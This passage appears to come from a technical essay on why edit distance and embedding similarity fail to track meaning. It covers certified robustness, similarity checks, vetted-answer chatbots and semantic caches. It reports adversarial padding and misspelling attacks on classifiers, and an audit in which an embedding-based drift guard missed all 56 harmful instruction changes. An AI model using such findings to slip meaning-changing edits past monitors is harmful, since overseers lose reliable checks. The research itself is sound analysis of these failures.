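If a few edits change a text's correct label, a classifier that keeps its original label is wrong. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "This film is good" as positive, with a certified radius of 1. "This film is not good" is one insertion away, so the certificate guarantees that the classifier will label it positive too. A larger certified radius makes the problem worse because it covers more texts whose correct label is different.

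Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). A classifier is too sensitive if its decision changes when the right label does not, and too invariant if its decision stays the same when the right label changes. They took a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 in the brightness of each pixel. They altered 100 images within that limit to look like other digits and asked people what they saw. When a program altered the images, people changed their answer for 37% of them, and the classifier agreed with people on 60%. When the researchers altered the images by hand, people changed their answer for 88%, and the classifier agreed with people on 12%.

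The certificate was mathematically correct, but the distance was badly chosen, since images within 0.4 of each other can show different digits. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. Otherwise, some input has a neighbour with a different label at distance e and another input with its own label farther away. A classifier with a certified radius below e can still mislabel the farther input, while one with a radius of e or more must mislabel the neighbour.

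They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, one correctly labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any new input correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

Their experiments concern images, but edit distance does not match differences in meaning either, as the pharmacy's two ibuprofen answers show. The mathematics problems in *CluCERT* are another example. The paper defines a radius of 1 to cover every replacement of one word, including replacing "five" with "six", which usually changes the right answer.

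Smoothing by deletion makes a classifier invariant by removing words from the copies it votes on. At a deletion rate of 90%, the word "not" is missing from nine copies in ten, so inserting it can change at most 10% of the votes. The method also leaves few words to classify when the text is short. For a seven-word answer such as "You cannot take ibuprofen with this medicine", 48% of the copies would contain no words.

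### Misspellings and padding

Certificates make more sense when the expected edits leave the right label unchanged. *RS-Del* tested its method on malware, which attackers disguise by adding or altering bytes that don't affect what the program does. Detection rules are often easy to evade this way. When the researchers ran a widely used set of rules on a sample of files, they found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker wants the altered file to remain malicious, so "malicious" remains the right label. If somebody made such a file harmless with a few edits, the certified detector would raise a false alarm, which usually does less harm than a missed virus.

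Spam is similar, since a spammer may pad an email with innocent words but still has to deliver the advertisement. The certificate covers only a limited amount of padding, though, and larger attacks may still succeed. In the example with p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the radius rises from 5 to 6 if the attacker can only insert words. AdaptDel+ reached an average radius of about 12 words on emails that average 228 words, and a spammer can easily add a few hundred.

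Misspellings usually leave the right label unchanged too, and Huang and colleagues tested their classifier against DeepWordBug, an attack that swaps or deletes characters within words. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 94.5% on 200 spam-filter emails and from 88.5% to 54.0% on 200 IMDB reviews. This doesn't contradict the certificates, because the attack could misspell more words than the average certified radius of about three. But the radius for reviews was too small to stop a determined attacker using only misspellings.

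An edit-distance ball includes changes of meaning as well as typing errors. The ball of radius 1 around "Take 5 mg" includes "Take 50 mg", whether one counts characters or words. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning. Some earlier methods certify a narrower set of changes, such as replacing words with listed synonyms or characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. These sets exclude many changes of meaning, but somebody has to decide which changes are harmless, and that can depend on the sentence.

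For the pharmacy, a certificate could ensure that "ibuprofin" leads to the same approved answer as "ibuprofen". But if a certificate of radius 1 covers the question "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?", it also covers the same question with an antihistamine in place of warfarin. The classifier would have to choose the same answer for both, although ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin and safe with the antihistamine. A classifier that answers both correctly has a radius of 0 at each question.

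## Why distance fails for errors of meaning

Replacing an antihistamine with warfarin is the smallest possible change by edit distance, although it makes a safe answer dangerous. The correction theorem's third premise requires only that the distance be a metric, and its fourth that the errors have a known bound in that metric. Both premises can hold even when a small distance corresponds to a serious mistake, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing a better distance.

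### What a useful distance must do

A useful distance puts the model's output closer to the approved response that fits the user's question than to any with a different meaning. The theorem guarantees this if the error is less than half the distance from the right response to the nearest one with a different meaning. So the distance must be small for the mistakes the model tends to make and large between responses with different meanings.

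Firer and Walker (2015), in *Matched Metrics and Channels*, state a similar requirement in terms of probability. They call a metric matched to a channel if the nearest codeword is always the one most likely to have produced the received word, whichever strings the code contains. Hamming distance is matched to the binary symmetric channel. Every metric matches some channel, but some channels have no matched metric. Their example has three symbols, and the table shows how likely each received symbol is for each transmitted one, with one possible choice of numbers:

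| | x sent | y sent | z sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x received | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| y received | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| z received | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The first row requires x to be closer to y than to z, the third requires z to be closer to x than to y, and the second requires y to be closer to z than to x. Since distances are symmetric, all three can hold only if the distance from x to y is smaller than itself. A language model would make errors in such a cycle if it tended to give the advice for drug X when asked about Y, the advice for Y when asked about Z, and the advice for Z when asked about X.

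The most probable correction may not be the safest. *Coding and Decoding Schemes for MSE and Image Transmission* (2014) gives each pair of messages an error value for how bad it is to deliver one in place of the other, and averages these values over everything the receiver might get. If confusing two storage instructions has an error value of 1 and reversing the ibuprofen advice has a value of 1,000, then reversing the advice once in 10,000 answers does ten times as much harm as confusing the storage instructions once in 100.

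*Coding in the Presence of Semantic Value of Information* (2011) uses such costs to place messages of similar value next to each other, so that a likely mistake does little damage. Experts in the field have to supply the costs. A code designer can then choose codewords to suit those costs, but the pharmacy has to work with the distances between English sentences.

### Counting words fails in both directions

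One word can reverse an instruction, and a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word. Compare the approved answer "You can take ibuprofen with this medicine" with two other sentences:

| Sentence | Meaning | Word edits | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| You cannot take ibuprofen with this medicine | Opposite | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ibuprofen is safe alongside these tablets | Same | 7 | 0.08 |

The last column gives the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

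If the model writes the paraphrase, the correction layer makes a worse error than confusing "yes" with "no". The paraphrase is seven edits from both ibuprofen answers but only six from "Call an ambulance now" and from "Store the tablets below 25 degrees", so the layer would replace a correct answer with a needless instruction to call an ambulance or with a storage instruction.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found the same pattern in a collection of short software and clinical instructions. Natural reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original sentence, while full restatements averaged about 0.06. Frias attributes this to the fact that people usually contradict an instruction by inserting or swapping a word, but have to replace most of the words to restate it in their own.

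Embeddings should do better, since sentences with no words in common can have similar embeddings. Whether embeddings satisfy the theorem's premises depends on both the axioms and how the embeddings rank texts.

### The triangle inequality is easy to repair

Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives two replacements for 1 minus cosine similarity that obey the triangle inequality. One is the angle itself. The other is the chord, or straight-line distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length 1, which equals √(2 − 2 cos θ) for an angle θ. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the measures give:

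| Measure | 0° to 45° | 45° to 90° | Sum | 0° to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − cosine | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.586 | 1 |
| Angle | 45° | 45° | 90° | 90° |
| Chord | 0.765 | 0.765 | 1.531 | 1.414 |

1 − cosine violates the triangle inequality because doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the measure, so two short steps add up to less than the single step that covers the same angle. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) proves that any measure that curves upwards in this way near zero violates the inequality.

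Measuring distance by angle instead of 1 − cosine removes a false guarantee but doesn't change the decoder's choice. In the earlier example, the codewords were at 0 and 90 degrees and the received vector was at 50. Measured by 1 − cosine, the vector seemed to lie within the correction radius of the first codeword, but the decoder returned the second. Measured by angle, the correction radius is 45 degrees, so the guarantee no longer covers an error of 50 degrees. The decoder still returns the second codeword, which is 40 degrees away.

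Van Dongen and Enright point out that converting cosine similarity to an angle or a chord length preserves the ranking of distances. If a reversal has a higher cosine than a paraphrase, it also has a smaller angle and a shorter chord. More elaborate geometry may not help either. Frias examined a program that scaled embeddings to length 1, moved them into hyperbolic space, a curved space in which researchers sometimes train embeddings, and ranked them by distance there. Because all the vectors had the same length, the new distance was an increasing function of the old one, so the ranking could not change.

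### Symmetry

The proof also requires a symmetric distance, but the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human judgements of similarity are not symmetric. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) reports an experiment in which 69 Israeli students chose between pairs of statements about countries. Sixty-six preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed between the groups. On average, the ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

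Tversky explained this by treating each object as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is. Shared features raise the similarity, and features that only one object has lower it. People concentrate on the subject of the comparison, so α is larger than β. Suppose North Korea and China share features worth 5, North Korea has others worth 3, and China has others worth 8. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 1.5 − 1.6 = 1.9, while China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 4 − 0.6 = 0.4.

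The asymmetry in ratings has proved hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, asked 84 American students about pairs of countries and animals, including five of Tversky's country pairs. When the questions covered one subject at a time, the country ratings averaged almost the same in both directions, 5.48 and 5.39 on a nine-point scale. A second experiment found asymmetries in some other judgements but not in rated similarity. Asymmetries appeared in ratings only when the same people judged both directions.

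Tversky also questioned the triangle inequality. In an example he did not test, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common. Forty years later, Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues tested the inequality in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments* (2017). They assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance, so adding distances corresponds to multiplying similarities. The triangle inequality then requires the similarity of Jamaica and Russia to be at least the product of the other two similarities.

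The ratings of 41.4% of participants violated this condition, compared with the 25% that random ratings would produce. Violations were significantly more common than chance for 4 of 19 sets of countries and 10 of 21 sets of other things, such as a razor, a knife and a fork. Yearsley and colleagues chose the sets to provoke violations, so the result shows that violations occur but not how often.

These experiments describe how people judge similarity, and an engineer can still choose a symmetric distance. But entailment between texts is also asymmetric. "You can take ibuprofen" entails "You can take ibuprofen if you do not take warfarin", because whatever is allowed without conditions is also allowed with one. The reverse does not hold. A symmetric distance has to give the same size to substituting either answer for the other, although the consequences differ. If the layer sends the conditional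 answer to somebody who needed the unconditional one, the user reads an unnecessary warning, whereas the opposite substitution may lead a user on warfarin to take ibuprofen and bleed.

A usable distance can exist even when errors are asymmetric. In the Z-channel, a transmitted 1 may arrive as 0 but a 0 never arrives as 1, much as a model might omit warnings but never invent them. Firer and Walker construct a matched metric for this channel, meaning a distance under which the nearest codeword is the most probable one. *Matched Metrics to the Binary Asymmetric Channels* (2016) proves that every binary channel with unequal error rates has such a metric. However, a matched metric may have no useful correction radius.

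### A distance that satisfies every axiom and corrects nothing

The metric axioms are weak, as Tversky noted. They hold even for a distance with only two values. Applied to meaning, it would be

D(x, y) = 0 if x and y mean the same, and 1 if they do not.

This treats all wordings in a meaning class as a single point, so the identity condition holds for meanings. Symmetry is immediate. For the triangle inequality, suppose x and z differ in meaning. A third text y cannot mean the same as both, so at least one of D(x, y) and D(y, z) is 1, and their sum is at least D(x, z).

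Unlike edit distance, this measure does not count a paraphrase as an error or a reversal of meaning as a near miss. But the minimum distance d between meaning classes is 1, so the correction radius, (d−1)/2, is 0. The layer can recover the right answer only from outputs that already have the right meaning. If no approved response has the same meaning as the output, all of them are at distance 1, and the layer has to abstain.

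Adding more distance values does not necessarily create a radius. Firer and Walker show how to turn any symmetric measure on a finite set into a metric, provided that only identical items are at distance zero. Their method rescales all other distances into a narrow range around 1, such as 0.7 to 1.3, without changing their order. The triangle inequality then holds because two steps of at least 0.7 add up to at least 1.4, which is more than any single distance.

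An operator could apply this to any ranking of mistakes, even one from a panel of doctors. But the minimum distance would be at most 1.3, so the guarantee would cover only errors smaller than 0.65. Since the smallest possible error would be 0.7, the guarantee would cover no errors at all. Nearest-response decoding might still work well if the ranking was good, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

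### An audit of similarity checks

Software already uses embeddings to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Some programs use them to discard duplicate documents or to mark an answer as correct. Others compare a rewritten instruction with the original and flag it if its meaning seems to have changed. All of them compare the cosine similarity of the two embeddings with a fixed cutoff.

Frias tested how far such scores follow meaning and how far they follow wording. For each of 20 original sentences, the test set contains four variants, which combine the same or the opposite decision with close or distant wording. An invented example for "Withhold the drug if the patient reports chest pain" might look like this:

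| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the drug if the patient mentions chest pain | Anyone complaining of a tight chest gets no dose |
| Opposite decision | Administer the drug if the patient reports chest pain | Anyone complaining of a tight chest still gets a dose |

There are 80 pairs, each with an original and a variant. Half are for judging whether two hypotheses are distinct, and half are for judging whether a rewrite preserves a constraint. Frias matched the word overlap of the variants without using any encoder, the model that computes the embeddings, and then ran nine encoder configurations based on seven models.

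The results use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same decision has a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen pair with opposite decisions, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if every same-decision pair scores higher than every opposite-decision pair, 0.5 if the score is no better than chance at separating them, and 0 if every opposite-decision pair scores higher than every same-decision pair. For wording, the same calculation compares pairs with close wording and pairs with distant wording.

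| Comparison | AUROC across encoders and tasks |
|---|---|
| Close or distant wording, with the decision held fixed | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Same or opposite decision, with word overlap held fixed | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Distantly worded agreements or closely worded reversals | 0.000 to 0.040 |

All nine configurations detected differences in wording almost perfectly, but they varied widely in how well they detected differences in decision. The last row imitates how people usually write. In 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, every reversal was closer to its original than any restatement was.

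Frias also audited a working system's drift guard, which was set to raise an alarm when the cosine fell below 0.60. The test had 56 changes that broke the meaning of an instruction and 15 rewrites that preserved it. The guard raised no alarms. One change turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.9608.

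| Change to the instruction | Number | Cosine with the original | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the meaning | 56 | 0.832 to 0.9997 | 1.4° to 33.7° |
| Preserved the meaning | 15 | 0.869 to 0.993 | 6.8° to 29.7° |

A stricter cutoff would not have solved the problem. Frias measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful changes the guard catches and the share of faithful rewrites it lets through. A guard that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. Even the cutoff that best fitted the test data scored below 0.58.

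The scores were most misleading when a change weakened "must" to "should" or altered a quantity or unit. On the instructions written in a separate session, the AUROC was 0.125 for weakened obligations and 0.067 for quantities, compared with 0.442 for negation.

These figures also undermine the fourth premise, which requires a bound on errors. The angles satisfy the triangle inequality, so an operator could use them in the theorem. The bound would have to be about 30 degrees to allow for all the faithful rewrites. A bound that large would also allow the change from "withhold" to "administer", a change of 16 degrees. The smallest angle came from a harmful change. If both versions of the drug instruction were approved responses, the correction radius could be at most 8 degrees, a cosine of about 0.99, and some faithful rewrites would fall outside it.

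Frias then tried three repairs: switching to one of the best encoders from the main test, adjusting the decision for word overlap, and using a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The table gives the scores on the first set of instructions and on the separately written set. The inference model's scores are AUROCs, but chance is 0.5 for every score in the table.

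| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Adjustment for word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Inference model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The adjustment for overlap failed because wording related to meaning differently in the second set. A developer who tested it only on the first set would have thought it worked.

The audit is small. It had ten pairs for each combination of task, decision and wording, one annotator labelled them, one language model generated the texts, and only one deployed system was covered from end to end. The low scores for particular kinds of change are therefore uncertain, but a guard that misses all 56 harmful changes does not work on these texts.

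### The best encoders can tell reversals from paraphrases

The same audit found that some embeddings do reflect the difference between agreement and reversal. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap with the original, about 0.72, the two strongest encoders separated them well:

| Encoder | Distinct hypotheses | Preserved constraints |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 0.900 | 0.790 |
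| mxbai | 0.895 | 0.820 |

With ten pairs on each side, an AUROC of 0.900 means the paraphrase outscored the reversal in 90 of the 100 possible comparisons. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 1. But 8 of the 18 results for the nine configurations were significantly better than chance.

With word overlap held constant, reversing the meaning of a text moved its embedding more than restating it did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias had at first reached the opposite conclusion from 180 comparisons in which the reversal kept closer to the original wording than the restatement did. The reversal moved the embedding less in all of them, which seemed to show that the encoders hardly register meaning. Frias suggests that tests that don't match word overlap may have created the common belief that embeddings cannot represent negation.

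This matters because a correction layer compares candidates with each other and does not always need a cutoff. If the right and wrong responses overlap equally with the output, a strong encoder may often pick the right one. An operator could try to equalize the overlap by writing all the approved responses to one pattern, although the model's wording would still affect it. Abstention needs a cutoff, however, and in Frias's test the best cutoff differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between closely and distantly worded pairs.

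A score that is right in 80% or 90% of comparisons can be useful, but it does not give a radius within which correction is guaranteed. The guarantee fails if even one harmful output within that radius is closer to a wrong response than to the right one.

### Training embeddings on negation

Larger tests also show that embeddings capture some information about negation but give it too little weight. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models gave the negation the higher similarity, and the ninth gave both the same. On sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, eight current models gave the paraphrase a higher similarity than the negation 77% of the time on average.

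Cao improved this without retraining the models. A cosine is a sum with one term for each entry, or dimension, of the vectors. For each dimension k, Cao calculated how much more it contributes to the similarity of a text and its paraphrase than to that of the text and its negation. If v̄ₖ is the average difference over the training examples, scaled so that the largest is 1, the dimension gets the weight

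wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a v̄ⱼ).

Increasing *a* puts more weight on dimensions that distinguish negations. This raised the average from 77% to 82%, and the best model's score from 84% to 89%. On a harder three-choice test that combines negations with antonyms, weights learned from 1,000 examples raised the average from 59% to 75%. Reweighting lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings in the first test by only about one point.

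Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, retrained an encoder called MPNet. They had a language model write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences. Training then moved each sentence closer to its hedged versions, such as "I will probably go to school", and away from its negated ones, such as "I will not go to school". The effect shows in the cosine similarity of other sentences to "Global warming is real":

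| Other sentence | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A denial that calls it a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| A claim that the evidence for it is insufficient | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| A statement that it is beyond doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before retraining, the sentence denying global warming was closer than the one affirming it. NevIR tests whether a model can match two contrasting queries to the right documents. Guessing would get 25% of pairs right; the model got 8.1% right before retraining and 40.6% after. But its average score on general document searches fell from 43.1 to 35.8, and more training on negation caused further losses on general tasks.

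The training also required deciding which changes are small. Truong and colleagues treated hedging as a minor change, which is reasonable for many purposes, but in Frias's clinical instructions, changing "must" to "should" is a dangerous error. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) notes more generally that what a model learns to treat as similar depends entirely on its training. A model that places paraphrases together may not place a question near its correct answer.

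Sometimes a model encodes a difference in meaning that its similarity score does not reflect. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that the difference between synonyms and antonyms appears in specific internal activations but not reliably in overall cosine similarity. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in models that match pictures to text. For a query such as "no umbrella", a picture without an umbrella should score higher than one with an umbrella. This happened in only 11% of comparisons with the standard model, CLIP, and in 9% to 19% with versions retrained on negation or sentence structure.

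Yet CLIP could detect the objects. Alshehri and colleagues had it estimate the probability p that a picture contains an umbrella, then ranked the pictures by 1 − p, the probability that they contain no umbrella. This raised the share of correct comparisons to 88.7%. The improvement came from handling "no" as a logical step outside the similarity score.

### A distance that already contains the answer

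Edit distance and ordinary embeddings are easy to calculate, but they can put an output closer to a harmful response than to the right one. A better distance would need to reflect what the output means, which differences matter to the user and which response the model should have given. The correction layer was meant to replace that judgement with a measurement of distance, but somebody would already have had to make the judgement to construct the distance. This agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' proof that, for classifiers, an aligned distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

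No metric can help if the model writes the wrong approved response word for word, because that output is already at distance 0 from the approved set. To choose the right response, the software would have to work out the answer from the user's question, which is the same task the model was given.

A pharmacist can decide in advance how dangerous it would be to confuse any two of the six approved answers, because there are only 15 pairs. But nobody can do the same for every sentence the model might write, so a person or another model has to interpret each new output. Comparing an output with a vetted answer may well be easier than answering the question from scratch, and a good judge could prevent many errors. The operator would then need to know how often the judge is wrong on new outputs, which can't be calculated from the minimum distance of the approved set.

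## Systems that return the nearest stored answer

Some working systems reply with stored answers. Certain health chatbots choose among answers that clinicians have approved, and software called a semantic cache reuses a language model's earlier answers. Both have to match each new question to a stored answer, and researchers have measured how often the caches return the wrong answer.

### Chatbots with vetted answers

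Cook, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support*, tested a chatbot called Brisa with 150 adults who had asthma. When a user typed a question, Brisa looked for a match in a database of questions and answers that medical professionals had checked. It sent the approved answer if it found a match, and otherwise abstained and directed the user to a reputable website and an asthma helpline. GPT-3.5 also drafted an answer that the user never saw. The draft could go into the database once a specialist had edited and approved it.

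The team had considered sending ChatGPT's answers directly. In trials, they sounded natural, but some were incomplete. Experts have refined the standard advice on asthma attacks over time, and a paraphrase that gives all the main steps can still leave out a caveat about certain medications. For advice like this, a meaning class may contain only one safe wording.

Relying on stored answers made the conversation stiffer. Of the 69 people in the satisfaction survey, 80% found Brisa's responses helpful, but only 46% said they felt personal. Only 12 people used the feature for free questions, and they asked 24 in all, which is too few to judge how reliably Brisa matched questions to answers.

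Fixed answers also make regulatory approval easier. Under EU medical-device rules, whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends on its purpose, whatever its technology. If it does, the manufacturer must show that it is safe. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reaching the last mile* that experts can review and clinically validate every response of a scripted chatbot in advance. If software instead retrieves the most relevant answer from an approved collection, the manufacturer must also validate how the software matches questions to answers.

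### How a semantic cache works

A semantic cache saves money and time by not running the model again for a question it has already answered. If somebody has asked "Which city is Canada's capital?", the cache can give the same answer to "What is the capital of Canada?". Microsoft's Azure and the LiteLLM software both offer such caches, according to Noshad, Zheng and Wu (2026), in *MVR-cache*. The usual design works like this:

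1. Compute the embedding of the new query.
2. Find the stored query with the most similar embedding.
3. If the similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.97, send the answer stored with that query. This is called a hit.
4. Otherwise, have the model answer, and store the new query with its answer. This is called a miss.

The cache measures the distance between two queries, whereas the correction layer measures the distance between an output and an approved response. On a hit, the model produces no new output to measure. The distance between stored answers doesn't matter, so a cache can hold both "You can take ibuprofen with this medicine" and its opposite without risk from their similar wording. The risk comes from near-identical queries that need different answers, such as questions about taking ibuprofen with an antihistamine and with warfarin.

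In coding terms, the stored queries are the codewords and the new query is the received word. If the cache stores a query only after a miss, and its search always finds the nearest entry, the stored queries also have a minimum distance, because any two of them have a similarity below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.97, they are more than 14 degrees apart. Filling the cache this way is the same construction as picking texts one at a time and crossing out everything near each one.

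The correction radius is then about 7 degrees, or a similarity of 0.992, but the cache serves hits out to 14 degrees, where a query may be close to several stored ones. Even within 7 degrees, the theorem only identifies which stored query was sent if the user's query is a damaged copy of one. It usually isn't, because somebody who asks about warfarin means warfarin. The second premise, that the sender transmitted a codeword, therefore fails.

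*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" as queries that a cache can match even though they need different answers. On two public benchmarks, a loose similarity threshold led to wrong answers for 11% to 34% of requests. The true rates are probably lower, because human reviewers found that the benchmarks had marked some acceptable answers as wrong.

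Raising the threshold reduces errors but also discards good matches. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examined 45,000 queries and found that the similarity scores of right and wrong matches overlapped heavily. The best threshold also varied widely from one stored query to another.

### A separate threshold for each stored query

vCache therefore learns from experience how far it can trust each entry. For a new query with similarity s to its nearest stored query, it estimates the probability that the stored answer is correct as

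p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t))).

This is a logistic curve, which rises from near 0 to near 1 as s increases. It passes one half at s = t, and γ sets its steepness. Every entry has its own t and γ. Whenever the model answers a new query, vCache checks whether the nearest stored answer would have been the same. It records the result as a label for that entry and refits the entry's curve.

The operator chooses a maximum error rate δ, also called the error budget. vCache then decides partly at random. With probability τ it asks the model, which it treats as always correct, and otherwise it sends the stored answer. The probability of a correct reply is τ + (1 − τ)p. For this to be at least 1 − δ, vCache needs

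τ ≥ 1 − δ/(1 − p).

Suppose that δ is 1% and that one entry has t = 0.9 and γ = 50:

| Similarity | Probability that the stored answer is correct | Probability of asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.95 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| 0.98 | 98.2% | 44.4% |
| 0.99 | 98.9% | 9.0% |
| 1.00 | 99.3% | 0% |

At a similarity of 0.95, vCache sends the stored answer to 13.2% of users. About 7.6% of those answers are wrong, so about 1% of all users with such queries get a wrong stored answer.

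vCache can't estimate t and γ precisely from a few labels, so it uses pessimistic values for both and calls the model more often than the table suggests. In tests by Schroeder and colleagues, it stayed within the chosen error rates. Compared with fixed thresholds and specially trained embeddings, it had up to 12.5 times as many cache hits and error rates up to 26 times lower.

The learned curve partly serves as a correction radius, but vCache derives it from past results rather than from the distance to neighbouring entries. vCache's guarantee is also weaker than a code's, because vCache limits how often users get a wrong answer but cannot predict which users will get one.

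### Spending an error budget

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, compared several kinds of cache on five streams of queries. Three streams contained chat prompts, classification tasks and web searches in random order. The other two drifted, meaning the kind of query changed along the way. They tested each stream with error budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, for a total of 15 tests.

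| Method | Tests within budget | Worst error rate, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 9 | 10.3 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.98 | 9 | 8.0 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Threshold calibrated once | 12 | 18.0 |
| vCache | 14 | 1.4 |
| Surplus, their own method | 15 | 0.8 |

A fixed threshold is set without regard to the error budget, so its error rate may be above or below that budget. The calibrated threshold came from conformal risk control, a statistical method for setting limits from labelled examples. The cache sent the first 10% of each stream to the model, set a threshold that kept errors on those queries within the budget, and used it for the rest of the stream.

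This worked on most of the tests but failed badly on a stream sorted by category. With an error budget of 1%, the error rate ended between 11.38% and 12.53%, because a threshold that suited the early categories did not suit the later ones. The correction theorem assumes a known bound on errors, and a bound measured on last month's traffic may similarly not hold this month.

vCache had the opposite problem on the three shuffled streams, where it used only 12% to 55% of its budget. Staying below the budget does no harm to users, and a pharmacy might be glad of it, but it means that the cache pays for many model calls it could have avoided. Cui and colleagues found two causes:

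- An entry needs four labels of its own before vCache will reuse its answer. Between 33% and 64% of decisions met an entry with fewer. For example, vCache sent "does cbd show on drug tests" to the model although it had stored an answer to "does cbd show up in drug test", because that entry had only three labels.
- vCache applies the limit to each query separately. In the example above, a query with a similarity of 1.00 has an error risk of about 0.7%, and the unused 0.3% can't go towards a slightly riskier query.

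Surplus groups paraphrases so that a new entry can draw on the labels of its group. It sorts queries into 48 levels of estimated risk and serves stored answers from the lowest level up, as long as the estimated total of errors stays within a shared budget.

To check those estimates, Surplus audits a random 20% of the queries it could have served from the cache. It sends them to the model and checks whether the stored answer would have been wrong. It serves an average of four queries from the cache for each one it audits, so ten errors in the audit suggest that users received about 40 wrong answers. Because the audits are chosen at random, this estimate is right on average whatever order the queries arrive in. If errors accumulate faster than the budget allows, Surplus stops serving the riskier levels.

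Surplus stayed within the budget in all 15 tests and served 40% more hits than vCache on the shuffled streams, though the gain can be small in absolute terms. With a 1% budget on web searches, the hit rate rose from 3.5% to 6.9%, so the model still answered more than nine in ten queries. On the sorted stream with the same budget, vCache had a hit rate of 38.9%, compared with 36.4% for Surplus.

### Agreement with the model

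In all these tests, an error means the stored answer doesn't match a reference. In ordinary use, the reference is a new answer from the model, so vCache records a correct match if the model made the same mistake in both answers.

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of vCache with five small models on questions that require combining several facts. The models answered only 8% to 38% of the questions correctly. Of the answers served from the cache, 62% to 92% were wrong, about the same as the models' own error rates. The cache still met vCache's guarantee, which limits disagreement with the model rather than factual error.

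Those percentages reflect weak models and hard questions, and a strong model would do far better. The general relation is simple. A reply can be wrong only if it differs from the model's answer or if the model's answer is wrong, so

share of wrong replies ≤ δ + the model's own error rate.

If the error budget δ is 1% and the model is wrong 3% of the time, up to 4% of users may get a wrong answer, and no choice of δ removes the model's 3%.

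An operator could instead compare stored answers with the truth, for instance by asking a pharmacist. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this in which about a tenth of queries came with the correct answer. The cache then had so few labels that it served only 3% of queries. When they removed vCache's pessimistic estimates, it served about 85% of queries, but the accuracy of the best model's replies fell from 37.9% to 30.9%.

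### Why no threshold can separate some right and wrong hits

Right and wrong matches overlap in similarity, so no threshold can fully separate them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, where a hit is valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new query. Suppose a stored answer is valid for one new query, q⁺, but not for another, q⁻, and q⁻ is at least as similar to the stored query as q⁺ is. Any threshold low enough to accept q⁺ then also accepts q⁻.

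For example, suppose the cache has stored "Can I take ibuprofen with my antihistamine?" and the answer "yes". The similarities here are invented:

| New query | Is the stored answer valid? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Is ibuprofen all right for a headache if I'm on hay fever tablets? | Yes | 0.85 |
| Can I take ibuprofen with my warfarin? | No | 0.95 |

A threshold of 0.85 or less accepts both matches. A threshold above 0.85 and up to 0.95 accepts only the dangerous match, and one above 0.95 accepts neither. Such pairs are probably common, since Frias's audit found that reversals usually score higher than restatements.

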